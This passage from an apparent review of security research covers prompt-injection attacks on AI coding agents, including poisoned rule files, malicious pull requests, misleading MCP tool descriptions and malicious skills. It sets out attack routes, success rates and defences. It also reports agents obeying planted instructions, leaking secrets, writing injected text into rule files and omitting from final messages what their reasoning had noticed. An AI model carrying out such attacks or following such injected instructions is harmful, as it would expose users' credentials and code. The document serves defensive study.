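The two stronger models never exposed the key, but they installed the vulnerable package almost every time. A request for a specific package version looks like ordinary project set-up, and it resembles the example Willison used to explain why a classifier would probably miss some attacks. An overall success rate for Opus 4.7 would hide this difference, because the average of its three results, 30%, is not representative of any of them.

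GPT-5.2's result of zero for the package is misleading in another way, because the model accepted the instruction as legitimate but left the installation to the user. In one example that Gadgil and colleagues describe, it moved the instruction into the main rule file, where every later session would load it.

The comparison between aims is imperfect because each instruction was in a different file, and only the one about the key was in a rule file that loads automatically. The samples are also small, so zero exposures in ten trials doesn't show that a model never exposes the key. A model that exposed it in a quarter of all sessions would still have about a 1 in 18 chance of not exposing it in any of ten trials.

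Gadgil and colleagues also ran sequences of sessions in the same workspace. Haiku 4.5 exposed the key in 60% of first attempts and in 100% of second ones. The researchers think the harmful code left in the project by the first session made the model less suspicious. Opus 4.7 again refused every time, but it left the instruction in the rule file in all ten sequences. If a user had later switched to a weaker model, the instruction would still have been there.

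An attacker might instead want code that works but contains a security flaw, which users would not notice until someone exploited it. Santos de Moura, Güler and Noller tested whether rule files could cause this in October 2026 (*Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files*). "Memory file" is their term for a rule file such as CLAUDE.md. They wrote rule files that described defensive checks (such as making sure a program does not read past the end of a list) as bad engineering. They worded the instruction to leave the checks out as a recommendation in one version and as a strict requirement in another. The agents then filled in missing sections of C and C++ programs in 36 tasks. Each task had an input known to crash the flawed program, so the researchers could test whether the new code was secure.

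The experiment used Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5, and OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, with Qwen 3.8 27B and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Compared with runs without a rule file, the share of secure code changed by −8 to +6 percentage points, and four of the six changes were improvements. In 30 of 204 comparisons, only one of the two versions was secure, and in 15 of those it was the version written with the rule file.

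These results make a large effect unlikely. The researchers could have missed a small one, because they ran each task only once and a difference of fewer than six tasks could have been chance. The models also write some insecure code without an attack, which makes the attack's effect hard to detect.

Santos de Moura and colleagues also compared the security of the code with what the agents wrote about the rule file. Claude Code mentioned the file in about two thirds of its final messages. The other two models often mentioned it in their recorded reasoning but rarely in the final message, which is the part a developer reads. The reasoning described the file as an attack in 18 sessions, but only four of those sessions' final messages mentioned the file at all. Recognising the attack also didn't reliably protect the code. In one session, DeepSeek's reasoning called the file adversarial and included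 a plan to ignore it, but the code was still insecure, even though the version DeepSeek wrote without the file was secure. This doesn't prove that the file caused the flaw, because the same model can write insecure code by accident.

### Attacks that had already worked on another agent

*AutoRedClaw* (Li, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) fully automates the design of such tests. It uses the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro to create an ordinary task, an attack, and the files and web pages that both require. It then tries the attack on OpenClaw, a personal assistant agent, and keeps it only if it succeeds. The researchers built a benchmark of 330 cases from the attacks that succeeded.

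Thirty of these are standard indirect prompt injections, in which an email, file or web page contains instructions meant to make the agent do something harmful in the same session. Codex with GPT-5.4 fell for seven of them (23.3%) and Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 for five (16.7%), a difference too small to rank the two products. Claude Code also completed the user's task in only 36.7% of these cases, compared with 70% for Codex, so it may have fallen for fewer injections partly because it got less done.

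Other cases involve rule files directly. In one set of 30, the attacks used outside content to try to get the agent to add a malicious instruction to its own rule file. They succeeded 76.7% of the time with Codex and 43.3% with Claude Code. In another set, the rule file already contained the instruction when the session began. Codex then carried out the harmful action in 63.3% of cases and Claude Code in 13.3%. The two sets used different attacks, so multiplying the rates would not give the chance that an attack succeeds at both steps.

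The first of these results seems to conflict with *Bad Memory*, in which Gadgil and colleagues reported that they could not easily make agents write injected text into their own files. But that was only an initial exploration, whereas Li and colleagues generated attacks in bulk and discarded about four fifths of those aimed at persistent files. An attacker can do the same, and Li and colleagues put the cost at no more than ten cents per successful attack.

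This filtering makes the cases a demanding test, but it also raises the attack success rates. Li and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.5 followed at most 1% of the attacks in two older benchmarks, AgentDojo and AgentDyn, and concluded that those benchmarks are out of date. Their own figures have the opposite bias, because every attack had already succeeded against one agent before they tried it on Codex or Claude Code. A rate of 16.7% shows that some attacks that work on OpenClaw also work on Claude Code, but it doesn't measure how often an arbitrary injection would succeed.

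### Why the rates differ

AIShellJack's 84%, CIPR's 45.5% and AutoRedClaw's 16.7% come from different models, tasks, attacks and settings, so nobody can attribute the gaps to any one of these differences. Comparisons within a single study are more informative.

In CIPR, GPT-5.4 leaked the data in 22.6% of runs in Codex and 7.7% in OpenCode, on the same tasks and without extra skills or rules. The harness seems to matter here, as it did in AIShellJack. But OpenCode also completed fewer tasks, 20.6% against 36.8%, and an agent that never starts the tests cannot trigger the code inside them. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest leak rate, 6.6%, and Zhu and colleagues call it the most resilient, but the same table shows that it completed none of its 610 tasks. The completion figures are doubtful, because another table gives 64.3% rather than 36.8% for the same Codex runs. Until someone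 resolves this discrepancy, CIPR is weak evidence that Claude Code is safer.

Newer models were not consistently harder to attack. In Codex, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 had almost the same rate on CIPR. In *Bad Memory*, GPT-5.5 did better than GPT-5.2 at protecting the private key but much worse on the other two aims.

The same run can count as a successful or failed attack, depending on how a paper defines success. Suppose a planted instruction tells an agent to find a password file and send it to an outsider, and the agent finds the file but then stops. AIShellJack could count this as a success because the agent ran part of the expected command. CIPR would count it as a failure because nothing reached the outsider's server. Both verdicts are defensible, since AIShellJack measures whether an outsider influenced the agent and CIPR measures whether the user lost anything.

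Approval settings probably matter a great deal, but these studies don't show how much. AIShellJack and CIPR let the agents act without confirmation, and AutoRedClaw used each product's default settings. None of them repeated its attacks with a person asked to approve each command. That person would surely stop some attacks, but by Anthropic's count users approve nearly all permission prompts, so other attacks would probably get through.

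### From a laboratory rate to a real risk

All of these experiments start with the tampered material already where the agent can read it. In practice, an attacker may fail to get it there. For example, a maintainer has to merge a rule file submitted in a pull request before it reaches everyone who works on the project.

If 1,000 developers each downloaded a rule file from a public collection, and one file in 200 contained a malicious instruction, five developers would have a tampered file. If their agents followed the instruction 84% of the time, about four of them would suffer an attack. If the agents followed it 16.7% of the time, fewer than one would, on average. If one file in 20 were malicious, 50 developers would be exposed, and there would be about eight attacks even at the lower rate. The share of tampered files therefore matters as much as how well agents resist them, and laboratory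 experiments cannot measure that share.

Repetition also matters, because an agent reads its rule file in every session. In AutoRedClaw, Claude Code acted on four of the 30 planted rule files (13.3%). It could be that four of the instructions work every time and the other 26 never do, in which case a user whose file contains one of the 26 is safe. But if each instruction has roughly a 13% chance of working in any session, a user with a tampered file has about a 76% chance of at least one successful attack within ten sessions.

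AIShellJack, CIPR and the study of insecure code ran each test only once, so they can't show whether the same attack would have a different result if repeated. *Bad Memory* ran ten trials per case. Haiku 4.5 exposed the private key in eight of the ten trials and GPT-5.2 in three, with the same instruction and task each time. Some attacks that fail in one session may therefore succeed in a later one, without the attacker changing anything.

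## Live tests of agents that handle issues and pull requests

In AIShellJack and CIPR, researchers gave the agent its task and decided what it could access. In a CI pipeline, a stranger's issue or pull request may start the agent, and what it can access depends on settings from GitHub, the agent's vendor and the project. Researchers have to run an attack on GitHub to find out whether it would get past all of these settings.

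### How a contribution starts an agent

Projects define such jobs in a workflow, a file in the repository that names the events that start a job and lists its steps. GitHub runs the job on a temporary machine called a runner. An early step usually copies the project's files onto the runner, and a later step starts the agent through an action, a reusable component. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each publish an action for their coding agents. The maintainer writes the prompt in advance, often with a placeholder that GitHub fills with the title and text of the contribution.

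For *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) collected 13,392 workflow files that use an AI action, from 10,792 repositories. Anthropic's action was the most common, appearing in 5,212 files, compared with 492 for OpenAI's and 244 for Google's.

A project can use one of these actions without being exposed. Wang and colleagues wrote a program that traces text from issues, comments and pull requests to the model's prompt, then looks for any check that would stop an outsider from starting the job. The text could reach a prompt in 881 workflows, 362 of which had an effective check. The researchers read the other 519 and judged 496 exploitable.

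Most of the 496 workflows did not involve a coding agent. In 393 of them, GitHub's ai-inference action sent text to a model and returned an answer for later steps to use. Those 393 are about half of the 795 workflows that use ai-inference, while only 13 of the 5,212 that use Anthropic's action were among the 496. People use the two actions for different jobs, but much of the gap is probably because Anthropic's action checks for write access by default and ai-inference has no such check. Maintainers had added an effective check of their own in only 56 of the 881 workflows.

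OpenAI's Codex project had one of the exposed workflows. Any new issue could start Codex, which chose labels for the issue and passed them to a second job that applied them. OpenAI acknowledged the report.

Wang and colleagues traced only the text that GitHub supplies with an event, not the files that arrive inside a pull request. In live tests, those files were the more effective route for attacks.

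### Attacks on real workflows

In *GitInject*, Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues (2026) tested attacks using GitHub's own infrastructure, targeting only repositories they owned. They published the study in June and revised it in November. For each run, their program creates a new repository, installs a real workflow and its secrets, and submits an issue or pull request containing the attack. GitHub then runs the job as it would for any project. The program checks the result, for example whether a secret appeared in a comment, and deletes the repository.

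The researchers tested workflows for Claude, Codex, Gemini and Cline, an open-source coding agent that they ran with OpenAI's models. Their eleven attacks aimed to steal a credential, corrupt a code review, discover private information or run up the owner's bill. Not every attack suited every workflow, so they tried 23 combinations of attack and workflow, each five times with each model they tested on it. In fifteen of these combinations, the attack worked with at least one model.

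Every provider was open to at least one attack that Isbarov and colleagues rated as high severity. The potential harm depends on the model. Against Claude Opus 4.7, the only attack that worked used a very long pull request to make the agent produce a very long response, which raises the owner's bill. One such run cost $1.11 in model charges, compared with $0.32 when the model refused. A hundred such runs would be a nuisance for a small project, but they would not send malicious code to its users.

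In the Cline workflow, by contrast, GPT-4o mini revealed the names of the owner's private repositories in response to an issue. Anyone could start that agent by mentioning it in a comment. The researchers suggest letting only project members start it.

### A rule file that nobody has merged

Earlier public attacks, including PromptPwnd and the Cline incident of February 2026, had used the text of issues and pull requests. GitInject's main finding concerns rule files. The attack works like this:

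1. An outsider opens a pull request that adds or changes a rule file, such as CLAUDE.md, along with some ordinary code. No maintainer has approved it.
2. The pull request starts the project's review job, and the job copies the project onto the runner with the proposed changes already applied.
3. The harness starts in that folder, finds the rule file and loads it as the project's standing instructions.
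4. The model begins the review, with the outsider's text already in its prompt as guidance from the owner.

The attacker doesn't need to get the file merged, because the agent has already acted on the file's instructions by the time a maintainer might reject the pull request.

Isbarov and colleagues also put the same instructions in the pull request's description to isolate the effect of the route. The table shows how many different attacks worked on each model, excluding the attack on the owner's bill.

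| Model | Through issue or pull request text | Through a rule file |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (preview) | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

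Seven of the nine models followed instructions in a rule file. In their fourteen paired comparisons, two for each model, the attack worked only through the rule file in ten and through both the rule file and the description in four. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted both routes, so the route changed the outcome in ten of all eighteen pairs.

The harness partly explains this. A model can learn to treat a stranger's description as untrusted, but the harness presents a rule file as the owner's instructions, and Anthropic's action instructed the model to "always read and follow" CLAUDE.md. Once the file is loaded, nothing in the prompt distinguishes an outsider's rules from the owner's. The choice of model also matters, since two models resisted. But Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most capable Gemini model in the study, followed both rule files, so a project can't rely on a newer model to prevent these attacks.

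The attack's wording mattered less than it did in AIShellJack. Isbarov and colleagues had a model write ten paraphrases of each of two attacks and tried them on Sonnet 4.5. All twenty worked when placed in a rule file and failed when placed in the description.

In the main tests on GitHub, all five runs of each test gave the same result, but five runs are too few to estimate a success rate precisely. The researchers calculate that zero successes in five runs is compatible with a true success rate as high as 43%, and five successes with one as low as 57%. Opus 4.7 resisted six different attacks, which is somewhat better evidence than resisting one attack five times. Even so, a failed attack in GitInject shows only that this particular attack failed, and an attacker who adapts might still succeed.

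### Whether a stranger could start the run

Isbarov and colleagues describe the providers as vulnerable in their default configuration, but GitHub restricts pull requests from forks more than that phrase suggests. Under the ordinary pull-request trigger, a job run for a fork's pull request gets only a read-only token and no access to secrets. Those secrets normally include the model provider's key, which the agent needs to run. Anthropic says that on public repositories its example review workflow therefore runs only on pull requests from branches within the same repository.

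GitInject's Claude and Codex workflows used this ordinary trigger. Their results are good evidence of what happens once a run has started with its secrets available. On a public project, a stranger could get that far only if the maintainers loosened a default or someone with write access called the agent on the stranger's pull request. The second is easy to imagine, since helping with outside contributions is one of these agents' main uses.

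For Gemini, Isbarov and colleagues changed the trigger to one that gives the job access to secrets even for pull requests from forks. Google documents this option with a security warning. Projects that want automatic reviews of strangers' pull requests have a reason to choose it, but it isn't the default.

### Stolen credentials and corrupted reviews

To steal a credential, the attacker needs the agent to find a secret on the runner and put it somewhere the attacker can read, such as a comment on the pull request. The reviewing agent already posts comments there as part of its normal work. In some workflows, the standard step that copied the project onto the runner also saved the job's access token there, where the agent could read it.

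The key for Google's model service was harder to get, because Gemini's harness withholds it from the commands the agent runs. A request for the key failed in every run with all three Gemini models when it was in the pull request's description, but worked when it was in a rule file. Microsoft (2026) separately found that Anthropic's action could expose workflow secrets through its file-reading tool when the agent processed untrusted content. Anthropic has since fixed this flaw.

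An attacker can corrupt an agent's code review without access to a secret or a shell. In GitInject's test of this attack, the pull request added a security check with a subtle flaw that could help an attacker guess a secret value. The rule file contained a note that a separate team handled that type of problem. Claude reviewed the rest of the code and raised only points unrelated to security. Without the rule file, it reported the flaw.

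This attack is harder to defend against than theft, because the agent will still produce a misleading review even if the project removes its shell, blocks its network connection and hides every credential. It may also be harder to notice, because the result is an ordinary comment with one finding missing. A person who also reads the security code may still catch the flaw, but if the maintainers treat a clean review as permission to merge, the attacker has got malicious code accepted, which is the aim of an ordinary supply-chain attack.

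Success is also harder to measure for attacks on reviews than for thefts. Isbarov and colleagues could confirm a theft by checking the repository for the secret. For reviews, they used a Gemini model to judge whether the review had missed the flaw, then checked each reported verdict themselves.

### The same attacks on GitLab and Hugging Face

Isbarov and colleagues repeated one theft and one corrupted review with Claude Code on GitLab, another service for hosting code, and on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Both attacks worked in all five runs on each platform when the instructions were in CLAUDE.md.

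The description was a weaker route on GitLab, as it was on GitHub, and no attack through it succeeded on GitLab. On Hugging Face, however, attacks through the description achieved the theft in all five runs and the corrupted review in one. The researchers suspect that the agent there gave the description the same standing as a rule file, but they did not examine its internals.

These repeat tests make it unlikely that the rule-file problem is specific to GitHub. They are weaker evidence about the other platforms' own products, because the researchers wrote both workflows themselves and did not test GitLab's agent, Duo.

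### What simulators miss

Most earlier tests of prompt injection used simulators, in which a program imitates the agent's tools and returns prepared answers. Isbarov and colleagues compared live results with those from three simulators, AgentDojo, InjecAgent and ToolEmu. They wrote ten attack tasks and combined them with five models and two ordinary jobs. Of the 100 combinations, 69 could be compared across all three simulators and the live system. The attack worked live in 14 of those 69, and the simulators missed between 71% and 100% of these successful attacks.

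When a simulator wrongly recorded an attack as failed, it was usually because the model had followed the planted instruction and looked for a token on the runner, but the simulated runner had none. Simulators also made the opposite error, counting data as stolen when GitInject's live set-up would have blocked the connection.

Whether an attack works can depend on details of the platform that the researchers' reasoning about the model would not have revealed. In one attack that Claude Sonnet 4.5 proposed, misleading text in a failed test's log led the agent to publish unreviewed code under an existing release number. This worked in all five attempts from the repository owner's account. From an outsider's account, the job never started, because the workflow required a piece of information about forks that GitHub leaves out.

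The 71% to 100% range is not a general error rate for simulators, because the choice of tasks was bound to produce a large gap. Six of the ten tasks depended on features that only a live runner has, such as saved credentials, and two more were included because real infrastructure blocks them. Isbarov and colleagues acknowledge that AgentDojo was never meant to imitate a CI runner.

The live figures also changed between versions of the study, from 80 successes in 100 combinations in an earlier version to 14 in 69 in the revision. Dropping 31 combinations could have removed at most 31 successes, so the researchers must also have changed how they determined or counted the live results. This makes the percentages less trustworthy, but the qualitative point still holds because a simulator can't reveal a credential it doesn't contain.

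### What the countermeasures cost

Isbarov and colleagues then tested defences against the nine attacks delivered through pull requests. They also gave the agents five ordinary review tasks to see how much useful work each defence prevented.

| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Attacks still working | Which attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 of 5 | 9 of 9 | All |
| Do not save the token when copying the project | 5 of 5 | 6 of 9 | Four corrupted reviews, theft of the Gemini key, the owner's bill |
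| Restrict the agent's tools | 4 of 5 | 5 of 9 | Four corrupted reviews, the owner's bill |
| Remove Markdown files before the agent starts | 4 of 5 | 3 of 9 | Both attacks through the description, the owner's bill |
| Run only for trusted authors | 4 of 5 | 0 of 9 | None |
| Let the agent advise but not merge | 4 of 5 | 9 of 9 | All, though the agent can no longer merge |
| Combine the token, tool and Markdown measures | 4 of 5 | 2 of 9 | A corrupted review through the description, the owner's bill |
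| Combine those three and run only for trusted authors | 3 of 5 | 0 of 9 | None |

The easiest recommendation is not to save the token, because this takes a one-line change (`persist-credentials: false` in GitHub's checkout step) and had no downside in these tests. Isbarov and colleagues advise it for every project that uses that step, with or without an AI agent. For fully automatic reviews of outside contributions, they recommend also restricting the agent's tools and removing Markdown files, the format of the rule files they tested.

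Running the agent only for trusted authors stops every attack in the table because all of them came from untrusted authors. It also means that outsiders get no automatic review, and reviewing their contributions may have been the reason for installing the agent. The test included only five ordinary tasks, so it gives a rough estimate of how much useful work the defenses prevent. One failed task lowers the score by a fifth, and another project might lose much more useful work or none.

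Projects can also require a maintainer's approval before an outsider's pull request runs any workflow. OWASP's *GitHub Actions Security Cheat Sheet* recommends requiring it for all external contributors, because an attacker who needs approval only once can get it with a harmless typo fix and then submit a malicious pull request. GitInject gives no success rate for this defence. The agent doesn't run until the maintainer approves, so the attack can't work before then. After approval the agent is as exposed as it was without the defence, so the maintainer has to check for changed rule files before approving.

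Removing all Markdown files also removes the project's genuine rules and documentation. It leaves rules in other formats in place, and vendors keep adding new kinds of configuration file.

Anthropic chose a more precise fix. Since version 1.0.74, its action has replaced certain settings in a pull request with the versions from the branch it would merge into, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-47751*, an entry in a public database of vulnerabilities. By late April 2026 the action also replaced the main CLAUDE.md, according to *fix*, a proposed extension by the contributor mahangu (2026). The agent keeps the owner's rules and never loads the outsider's version of that file as instructions. Where this works as intended, GitInject's attacks through the main CLAUDE.md should fail. Isbarov and colleagues caution that any of their results may have changed since they reported the problems to the vendors.

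The drawback is that a team can't try out new rules in a pull request before merging them. In July, GitHub (2026) changed Copilot code review to allow this, so it now reads rule files from the pull request's own branch, including CLAUDE.md and GEMINI.md. The same update put reviews behind a firewall by default, which should make stolen data harder to send out but does not prevent a corrupted review. Copilot also posts its reviews as comments by default, and GitHub does not count them towards a project's required approvals. GitInject did not test Copilot, so its results don't show how often a rule file in a pull request could make Copilot overlook a flaw.

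## Tests and surveys of MCP servers and skills

Developers can also bring an attacker's material into a project by connecting an MCP server or installing a skill. The attacker then doesn't need anyone to merge a pull request or assign an issue to an agent. Some researchers have built misleading servers or skills and tested agents on them, while others have examined those already available.

### How an MCP server can affect an agent

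The harness usually loads tool descriptions at the start of a session, so the model reads the publisher's words even if it never uses the tool. Security researchers call a misleading description "tool poisoning". For example, a tool that adds two numbers could take a note as a third input, and its description could include an instruction to fill the note with the contents of a private file. The model would then send those contents to the tool during what looks like an ordinary calculation. A description can also affect how the model uses other servers' tools, for instance by including a statement that the model must call the described tool first.

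The results the model reads after a tool call can also contain instructions. These can come from the publisher or from a stranger whose text a legitimate server fetched, as with GitHub's own MCP server.

The server is also a program, and what its code can reach depends on where it runs. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) distinguishes local servers, which run on the user's machine under the user's account, from remote ones, which the agent contacts over the internet. Malicious code in a local server can read the user's files without involving the model. A remote server can't read those files directly, but it receives everything the agent sends it and may have access to the user's accounts with other services.

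Finally, the publisher can change a server after the user has approved it, which researchers call a "rug pull". A remote server can return new tool descriptions without the user installing anything. The protocol lets a server announce that its list of tools has changed, but a malicious server can leave out the notice. A harness could store the approved descriptions and ask the user to approve them again if they change. That would not catch an update that changes only the code, as happened with the email server postmark-mcp.

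### A test of misleading tool descriptions

Huang, Huang and Milani Fard tested seven products in November 2025 for *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?* (March 2026). They connected each product to a malicious MCP server on their own machine and made a harmless request, such as adding two numbers.

The server's tools had misleading descriptions written for four purposes: to obtain private files, to record the user's requests and every tool the agent used, to make the model show a link that hid its real destination, and to make it download and run a script. The researchers rated a product "safe" if it prevented the attack, "partial" if the attack went ahead with warnings or limits, and "unsafe" if the attack succeeded undetected.

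| Product | Read private files | Record tool use | Show a deceptive link | Run a downloaded script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Desktop | Safe | Partial | Safe | Safe |
| Claude Code | Partial | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Cursor | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Cline | Safe | Safe | Safe | Unsafe |
| Continue | Safe | Safe | Partial | Safe |
| Gemini CLI | Partial | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Langflow | Partial | Partial | Safe | Partial |

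Cursor failed all four tests. In the first, it read two private files and passed their contents to the tool, while the user saw only a request to add numbers.

The products in the table ran different models, so the results don't rank them fairly. Claude Desktop, Claude Code and Continue used Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini CLI used Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Cursor used its default selection of several models. Cursor's failures could come from its harness, its models or both. The three products with the same model got different results, so the harness probably matters. However, Huang and colleagues report only one outcome per test, so some of the differences could be chance.

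Some of the ratings also depend on things other than whether a product resists a misleading description. Claude Code and Gemini CLI were safe from the deceptive link because, according to the researchers, their terminals could not display one. Cursor and Cline ran the downloaded script when explicitly told to, so that test partly measures whether a product obeys its user. Huang and colleagues name Cline as one of the two most secure products, which is hard to reconcile with the "unsafe" rating in its row.

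The comparison of security features is more useful because it shows where the protection came from. Five of the seven products accepted tool descriptions without checking them, and the other two checked them only partially. When an attack failed, it was often because the model refused. A user who switches to a more easily misled model may therefore lose that protection without noticing any change in the product. Only Cline clearly displayed all of a tool's inputs before a call, so an attentive user could spot a private file among them. All these products have changed since November 2025, and a new test might rank them differently.

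### Flaws in honest servers

Huang and colleagues built a deliberately malicious server. The large surveys mostly look for mistakes in servers whose developers meant no harm, and a high rate of mistakes does not imply a high rate of malice. The mistakes still matter because an outsider who can run commands on one of these servers may be able to change the descriptions and results it sends to every connected agent.

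*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, May 2026) used two search engines for internet-connected devices and found 7,973 live servers. Of these, 3,233 (40.55%) let anyone use their tools without logging in. Another 29% required a fixed key, and about 30% used OAuth, a standard that lets people give a program access to an account without sharing their password.

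An open server is not necessarily dangerous, since some provide only public information. Zhou and colleagues checked a random sample of the open servers and found that most were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data. But one, which a company had meant for internal use, gave anyone access to more than 5,000 customer records.

They also tested the login process of 119 servers that used OAuth, and every one had at least one flaw. The most common flaw, found in 114 of them, let anyone register a new program and choose where the server would send the result of a login. An attacker could register their own address, then mislead a person rather than a model by sending them a link to the genuine login page. The attacker could then receive a code that might give access to that person's account.

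The 119 servers are about 5% of the 2,428 that used OAuth. Zhou and colleagues could test only servers that let new programs register automatically, and the most common flaw is in that feature. The result therefore doesn't mean that every MCP server with OAuth is flawed.

Padilla went further in an assessment published in August 2026 by calling servers' tools to see whether they could be misused. Four scans in July found 640 servers, and Padilla tested 414 of them. The tests and a manual review found 68 vulnerabilities worth reporting, 19 of which were public when the study appeared. One document-search tool was open to SQL injection, and another tool would fetch any web address it was given, apparently including an internal address from which cloud servers obtain their credentials. Padilla inferred the access to that internal address from a delay of 11.9 seconds, compared with 0.3 seconds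 normally, and did not retrieve any credentials.

Padilla's most prominent figure is that 91.8% of the tested servers lacked OAuth. Padilla sometimes calls these servers "unauthenticated", but a server without OAuth may still require a key. The one scan that counted servers whose tools needed no credentials at all found 106 out of 464, or 22.8%. The 91.8% is probably also too high for remote servers in general, because Padilla could not test servers that rejected the first requests, and those are more likely to have a login. In Zhou and colleagues' larger sample, about 70% lacked OAuth.

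Such figures also go out of date quickly. Of the 464 servers in Padilla's third scan, 193 (41.6%) had disappeared three days later. Only nine of the 41 that Padilla had rated critical had disappeared, so the riskiest servers seem to stay online longer than the rest.

Neither survey covers local servers, which outsiders can't reach over the internet. *MCP-in-SoS* (Kumar, Srikanteswara and colleagues, 2026) examined the source code of 222 popular MCP servers written in Python, which people can run locally or remotely. It used programs that search code for known kinds of weakness without running it, and they found at least one in 191 of the servers (86.0%). The most common finding was a missing check on whether the caller has permission to do something. That is serious on a public server but may not matter on a local one that only the user's own harness can start. So 86% of the servers had something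 to investigate, but the share that an attacker could exploit may be much lower.

None of these three surveys establishes how many servers are malicious. Padilla's tests flagged 47 of the 414 servers for tool poisoning by looking for suspicious phrases and unannounced changes to the list of tools, but an honest developer could have triggered the second check by updating a server during the test. Zhou and colleagues cite an earlier study that reported tool poisoning in 5.5% of 1,899 servers, but they also class it as a flaw rather than an attack. Kumar and colleagues do, however, summarise experiments in which researchers built malicious servers at low cost and people struggled to recognise them.

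### How a skill combines instructions with scripts

Researchers have made more progress in counting malicious skills, which they can download and run in a sandbox. A skill's instructions are in a text file called SKILL.md, which may tell the model to run scripts from the same package. Liu, Chen and colleagues point out in *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) that these scripts run on the user's machine with the user's permissions.

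An attacker can put the harm in a skill's scripts, its text or a combination of the two. Liu, Chen and colleagues found a calculator skill whose script gave an outsider remote control of the computer. An email skill needed no harmful code, because its text told the agent to copy an attacker into messages with several recipients and not to mention this to the user. A third skill was a near-exact copy of a legitimate one for making presentations, with three added lines that told the agent to run a backup script, which uploaded the user's files to the attacker. Someone who read only the text or only the script could miss the attack, because the backup step looks sensible and many legitimate programs upload files.

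Text in a skill can also steer an agent towards a particular package, so the harmful code can be in that package rather than in the skill.

### How many skills are malicious

Liu and colleagues collected 98,380 skills in January 2026 from two registries that list skills hosted on GitHub. They searched the text and code for suspicious patterns, which left 4,287 candidates. They then ran each candidate for up to a minute in an isolated environment containing fake credentials and watched for suspicious behavior, such as attempts to send the credentials out. Two researchers reviewed the 762 skills flagged in this step and confirmed 157 as malicious. The registries have since removed or delisted all 157.

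The malicious share is at least 157 ÷ 98,380, or about 0.16% (roughly one skill in 630). The researchers checked a sample of 413 of the 4,130 unconfirmed candidates and found that 1.9% were attacks they had missed. At that rate, all the unconfirmed candidates would include about 78 more malicious skills, raising the share to about 0.24%. Another 93.2% of the sample contained code or instructions that had not activated within the minute. These are not necessarily harmful, but if one in ten were, the total share would rise to about 0.6%. The skills that matched no suspicious pattern could include further attacks.

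Even an exact figure for the share of listed skills that are malicious would not measure their share of installations, because it counts a skill that nobody uses the same as one with thousands of users. Suppose two of a registry's 1,000 skills are malicious, a share of 0.2%, and people install each honest skill ten times. Malicious skills then make up about 9% of all installations if people install each one 500 times, but only 0.02% if they install each one once. Download counts may not give a reliable share of installations either, since attackers can inflate them.

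That warning about downloads comes from researchers at the security company Snyk. In *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii et al., 2026), they scanned a historical copy of ClawHub, a marketplace where people publish skills, and confirmed 76 malicious ones. The third survey, *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia et al., 2026), contains 703 malicious skills from ClawHub.

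| Where the skills came from | Skills examined | Confirmed malicious | Largest known source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two registries, January 2026 | 98,380 | 157 | One actor, with 85 skills |
| ClawHub, early February 2026 | 3,984 | 76 | One publisher, with more than 40 similar skills |
| ClawHub, from public reports, published June 2026 | No total | 703 | Two accounts, with 569 skills |

The rise from 0.16% to 1.9% in the first two rows is not evidence of a trend, because the samples are only weeks apart and come from different places. Snyk's report is dated 5 February, although it appeared on a preprint server only in May. The researchers also used different methods to choose what to check. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues did not have time to review every skill that their scanner flagged, so 76 is a minimum too, and they counted a skill again if someone republished it under a new name.

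The 703 skills can't be used to estimate what share of all skills is malicious. Guo and colleagues started from public reports of malicious skills, looked for others by the same accounts, and recovered deleted ones from the history of their repositories. This is a good way to collect examples, but it doesn't provide a representative sample of honest skills for comparison. The three counts also can't be added together, because the two ClawHub collections overlap.

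Researchers would have to repeat one survey with the same method to measure a trend. The registries have also grown. SkillsMP, the larger of the two that Liu and colleagues searched, had about 73,000 skills in their January sample and more than 1.6 million when Guo and colleagues wrote. The number of malicious skills could have increased tenfold while their share fell.

News reports sometimes quote a much higher figure from Snyk, that 13.4% of the skills had at least one critical security issue. That is the share its scanner flagged for signs such as a download from an unknown site, and it includes skills that nobody confirmed as malicious. The researchers separate malicious skills from vulnerable ones, whose developers meant no harm but exposed their users to it. For example, 17.7% of the skills on ClawHub fetched content from third parties, which could let outsiders inject instructions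 through a non-malicious skill.

### A new kind of attack or ordinary malware

Most of the known malicious skills use familiar techniques. In *MalSkillBench*, 607 of the 703 (86.3%) told the user or the agent to install something else first, and that was the malware. Phishing emails do much the same when they urge people to install a security update. More than a third of the skills targeted cryptocurrency. Guo and colleagues found one skill whose script worked the same way as code from a malicious PyPI package, except that it contacted a different address.

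VirusTotal, a Google service that checks files with many antivirus programs, detected 87.9% of the 703 skills. The rate was high because most of them delivered separate malware, and VirusTotal detected 99.3% of those. It detected only three of the 33 that stole credentials directly.

The surveys seem to disagree about how much these attacks depend on misleading the model. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues report that 91% of their 76 malicious skills used prompt injection, while Guo and colleagues describe such attacks as nearly absent from their 703. Different definitions probably explain much of the gap. Snyk's category covers any deceptive instruction outside a skill's stated purpose, which could include an instruction to install a fake prerequisite. Guo and colleagues mostly classify those skills by what the installed program does, though not entirely consistently, since they also use a fake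 prerequisite as their example of how prompt injection has spread to skills.

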